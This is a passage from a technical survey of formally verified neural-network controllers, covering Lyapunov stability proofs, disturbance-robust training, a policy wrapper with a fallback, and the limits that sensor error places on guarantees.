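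The area near the goal is the hardest to verify because V and its decrease both approach zero there, so even a slightly loose bound can make the proof fail. In the one-dimensional example, let V be |x| and κ be 0.1. The parallel lines bound the next |x| only by |x|/2 + r/4, which guarantees a 10 percent decrease only if |x| is at least 0.625r. Shrinking the cell around the target does not help, because the same proportion of it remains unproved. Splitting the cell exactly at the target makes the bounds exact, and Yang and colleagues changed the program's splitting rule to encourage such splits.

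They trained the controller and V together. A gradient attack searched for states that violated the condition, and training then adjusted both networks to remove the violations. The slow verifier ran only after training. A penalty on large weights made the finished networks easier to bound.

| System | What the controller observes | Variables in the proof | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Full state | 2 | 33 s |
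| Pendulum | Angle only | 4 | 94 s |
| Drone in two dimensions | Full state | 6 | 1.1 hours |
| Drone in two dimensions | Six lidar distances | 8 | 8.9 hours |

In the pendulum task where the controller observes only the angle, the motor could supply a third of the torque needed to hold the pendulum horizontal. Even so, the set of states with V below ρ extended beyond the box, so the certified region, which includes only states inside the box, reached the box's edges. For the drone, the older condition failed during training because the attack could always find a violation somewhere in the box.

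When the controller observes only part of the state, a second network estimates the rest. The proof then covers pairs of a true state and an estimation error, so it has more variables. Proofs of this kind gave the first formal guarantees for neural controllers with partial observations. They allow for error in the initial estimate but assume exact sensor readings.

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control* (2024) uses the verifier's splitting during training too. It treats partial observation the same way, so the verifier must again handle more inputs and an extra network. Zhou and colleagues' stability proofs for a cart and a drone are also certificates of this kind.

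### Controllers that tolerate disturbances

A Lyapunov condition for an undisturbed system may fail as soon as a gust of wind pushes the system outwards. Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, allow for disturbances with a weaker condition. V may increase during a step, but by no more than

γ²·(size of the disturbance)² − (distance from the goal)²

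The next state must also stay in the certified region under every permitted disturbance. As in the earlier work, a gradient attack guides the training and α,β-CROWN checks the result. It cannot prove a strict inequality at the goal, where both sides are zero, so the check excludes a tiny area around the goal.

They tested a half-metre pendulum in two ways. In the first test, an outside torque of up to 0.075 newton metres, a tenth of the motor's limit, could act on the pendulum at any time. In the second, the motor's actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25 percent. The table gives the verification time and the certified area in the plane of angle and angular velocity (in radians times radians per second).

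| Method | Outside torque: area | Time | Motor error: area | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic constraints alone | 0.16 | 2 s | 0.80 | 2 s |
| α,β-CROWN, before training | 8.2 | 9 min | 6.0 | 21 min |
| After training V | 10.8 | 33 min | 7.1 | 99 min |
| After training V and the controller | 12.5 | 26 min | 8.1 | 96 min |

The first two rows use the same controller and V, so the 51-fold difference in the first test comes entirely from how tightly the verifier encloses known functions such as the sine and the motor's torque limit. Training added another 52 percent. It could not have added much more without changing the networks, because the area in which the attack found no violation was only 13.1.

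An area of 12.5 equals that of a rectangle from −1 to 1 radian and from −3.1 to 3.1 radians per second. The controller also has two internal variables, so the proof covers four variables. The area includes every pendulum state that lies in the certified region for at least one setting of these internal variables.

The limit on the pendulum's deviation is much weaker than the guarantee that it stays in the region. Junnarkar and colleagues set γ to 100, so a typical disturbance of 0.075 permits a typical deviation of 7.5 over a long run, which is larger than a full turn of 6.3 radians. The proof assumes that the equations of motion are known apart from the stated disturbance, and that the controller observes the angle and velocity exactly.

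### Wrapping an uncertified policy

The previous methods verify the network that controls the system. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) leaves that network unverified and limits how often it can act. Its method, CALF-Wrapper, combines a policy trained by reinforcement learning, a critic network that estimates that policy's future reward, and a fallback policy that must be known to reach the goal from every state, even if slowly.

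The wrapper stores a record value of the critic. At each step, it uses the trained policy if the critic's current output exceeds the record by at least a threshold ν, and then updates the record. Otherwise it uses the fallback or, with a probability that falls over time, the trained policy. At the goal it always uses the fallback.

In the proof, each new record exceeds the last by at least ν, so if the critic's output has a maximum, there can be only finitely many records. The probabilities of a random choice have a finite sum, so with probability 1 random choices also stop eventually. From then on the fallback acts alone, and it reaches the goal from whatever state the system is in. If the fallback succeeds only with some probability, the wrapped policy succeeds with at least that probability.

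The proof requires neither an accurate critic nor a model of the dynamics, although proving that the fallback works may require such a model. The proof also guarantees little over a short episode. For the pendulum, the critic's maximum is 0 and ν is 0.0155. If the critic starts at −100, the rule permits up to 6,451 new records, but an episode has only 200 steps.

Malaniya and colleagues prove bounds for finite times too, under stronger assumptions. One of them limits the probability that the system ever strays further than R from the goal during T steps:

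probability ≤ (T + 1) · Δ/R

where Δ is a limit on the average distance at any time. For 200 steps and a risk of 1 percent, R has to be 20,100 times Δ.

The experiments give a better idea of short-term behaviour. The next table shows the average reward over 100 episodes with well-trained policies and, in brackets, how often the system ended in the goal region. If one ignores the rule for the goal region, random choices alone give the trained policy on average at least 10 percent of the steps in the Guarded setting and at least 70 percent in the High setting.

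| Task | Fallback alone | Guarded | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −373 (100%) | −203 (100%) | −274 (92%) |
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | −763 (100%) | −481 (100%) | −440 (100%) |
| Steering an underwater vehicle | −660 (100%) | −498 (100%) | −522 (100%) |
| Robot collecting a treasure | −30 (100%) | 33 (100%) | 34 (6%) |

The Guarded setting scored higher than the fallback in all four tasks and always reached the goal. The trained pendulum policy on its own scored −341 and reached the goal in only 77 percent of episodes. However, the wrapper does not prevent low rewards. With a poorly trained policy for the underwater vehicle, the Guarded setting still reached the goal every time but scored −1,889, compared with −660 for the fallback.

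The wrapper does not prevent collisions or other violations on the way to the goal either. It addresses failure to reach the goal, while most of the methods in this section address violations. CARRL failed in this way at large ε, where the vehicle avoided its neighbour but never arrived. In principle, CARRL could serve as the wrapper's trained policy. False observations could not invalidate the counting argument, because the critic's output would still have a maximum. But the fallback would have to reach the goal despite the same false observations, and the vehicle could still collide on the way.

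### Large regions and large sensor errors

A certificate can cover a very large region of true states and still allow almost no error in observing them. The one-dimensional vehicle shows the difference. Suppose its sensor can be wrong by up to ε at every step. The controller then moves the vehicle by half of a slightly wrong distance, and the radius of the true set changes as follows:

next r = r/2 + ε/2

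The radius settles at ε whether the vehicle starts within 1 metre or 100 metres of its target. With the parallel lines, the certified radius becomes 0.75(r + ε) at each step and settles at 3ε. For a sensor error of 0.5 metres, the vehicle ends up within 0.5 metres of the target, but the certificate only proves that it ends up within 1.5 metres. A larger starting region only delays convergence to these limits, while a larger sensor error permanently weakens the best possible guarantee.

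Forward reachability is the only certificate above that was tested with readings that could be wrong at every step. The drone's error of 0.001 was 500 times smaller than the half-metre error in the collision-avoidance run. The pendulum's disturbances act on its torque, so its controller still receives the pendulum's correct position.

Collision avoidance also lacks the known dynamics that these proofs rely on, because the second agent's movement is unknown. One could treat that movement as a disturbance with a speed limit. If the agent can move at 1 metre per second in any direction and its initial position is uncertain by 0.5 metres, it could be anywhere within 7.5 metres of its estimated starting point after 7 seconds. Avoiding an area that large would rule out most routes unless the analysis also accounted for the vehicle's ability to observe the agent again and react.

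An invariance certificate could do this by proving that, for every true state in a region and every reading within 0.5 metres of the true position, the chosen heading keeps the vehicle in the region. The verifier would have to cover the true state and the reading error together. That could mean up to 13 variables, 11 for the collision-avoidance network's inputs and two for the error, although some, such as each agent's size, stay constant. The eight-variable drone proof took 8.9 hours, and Yang and colleagues name the number of variables as the main remaining obstacle. The network would probably also have to be trained for the certificate, since an ordinary Q-network may have no invariant region large enough to be useful.
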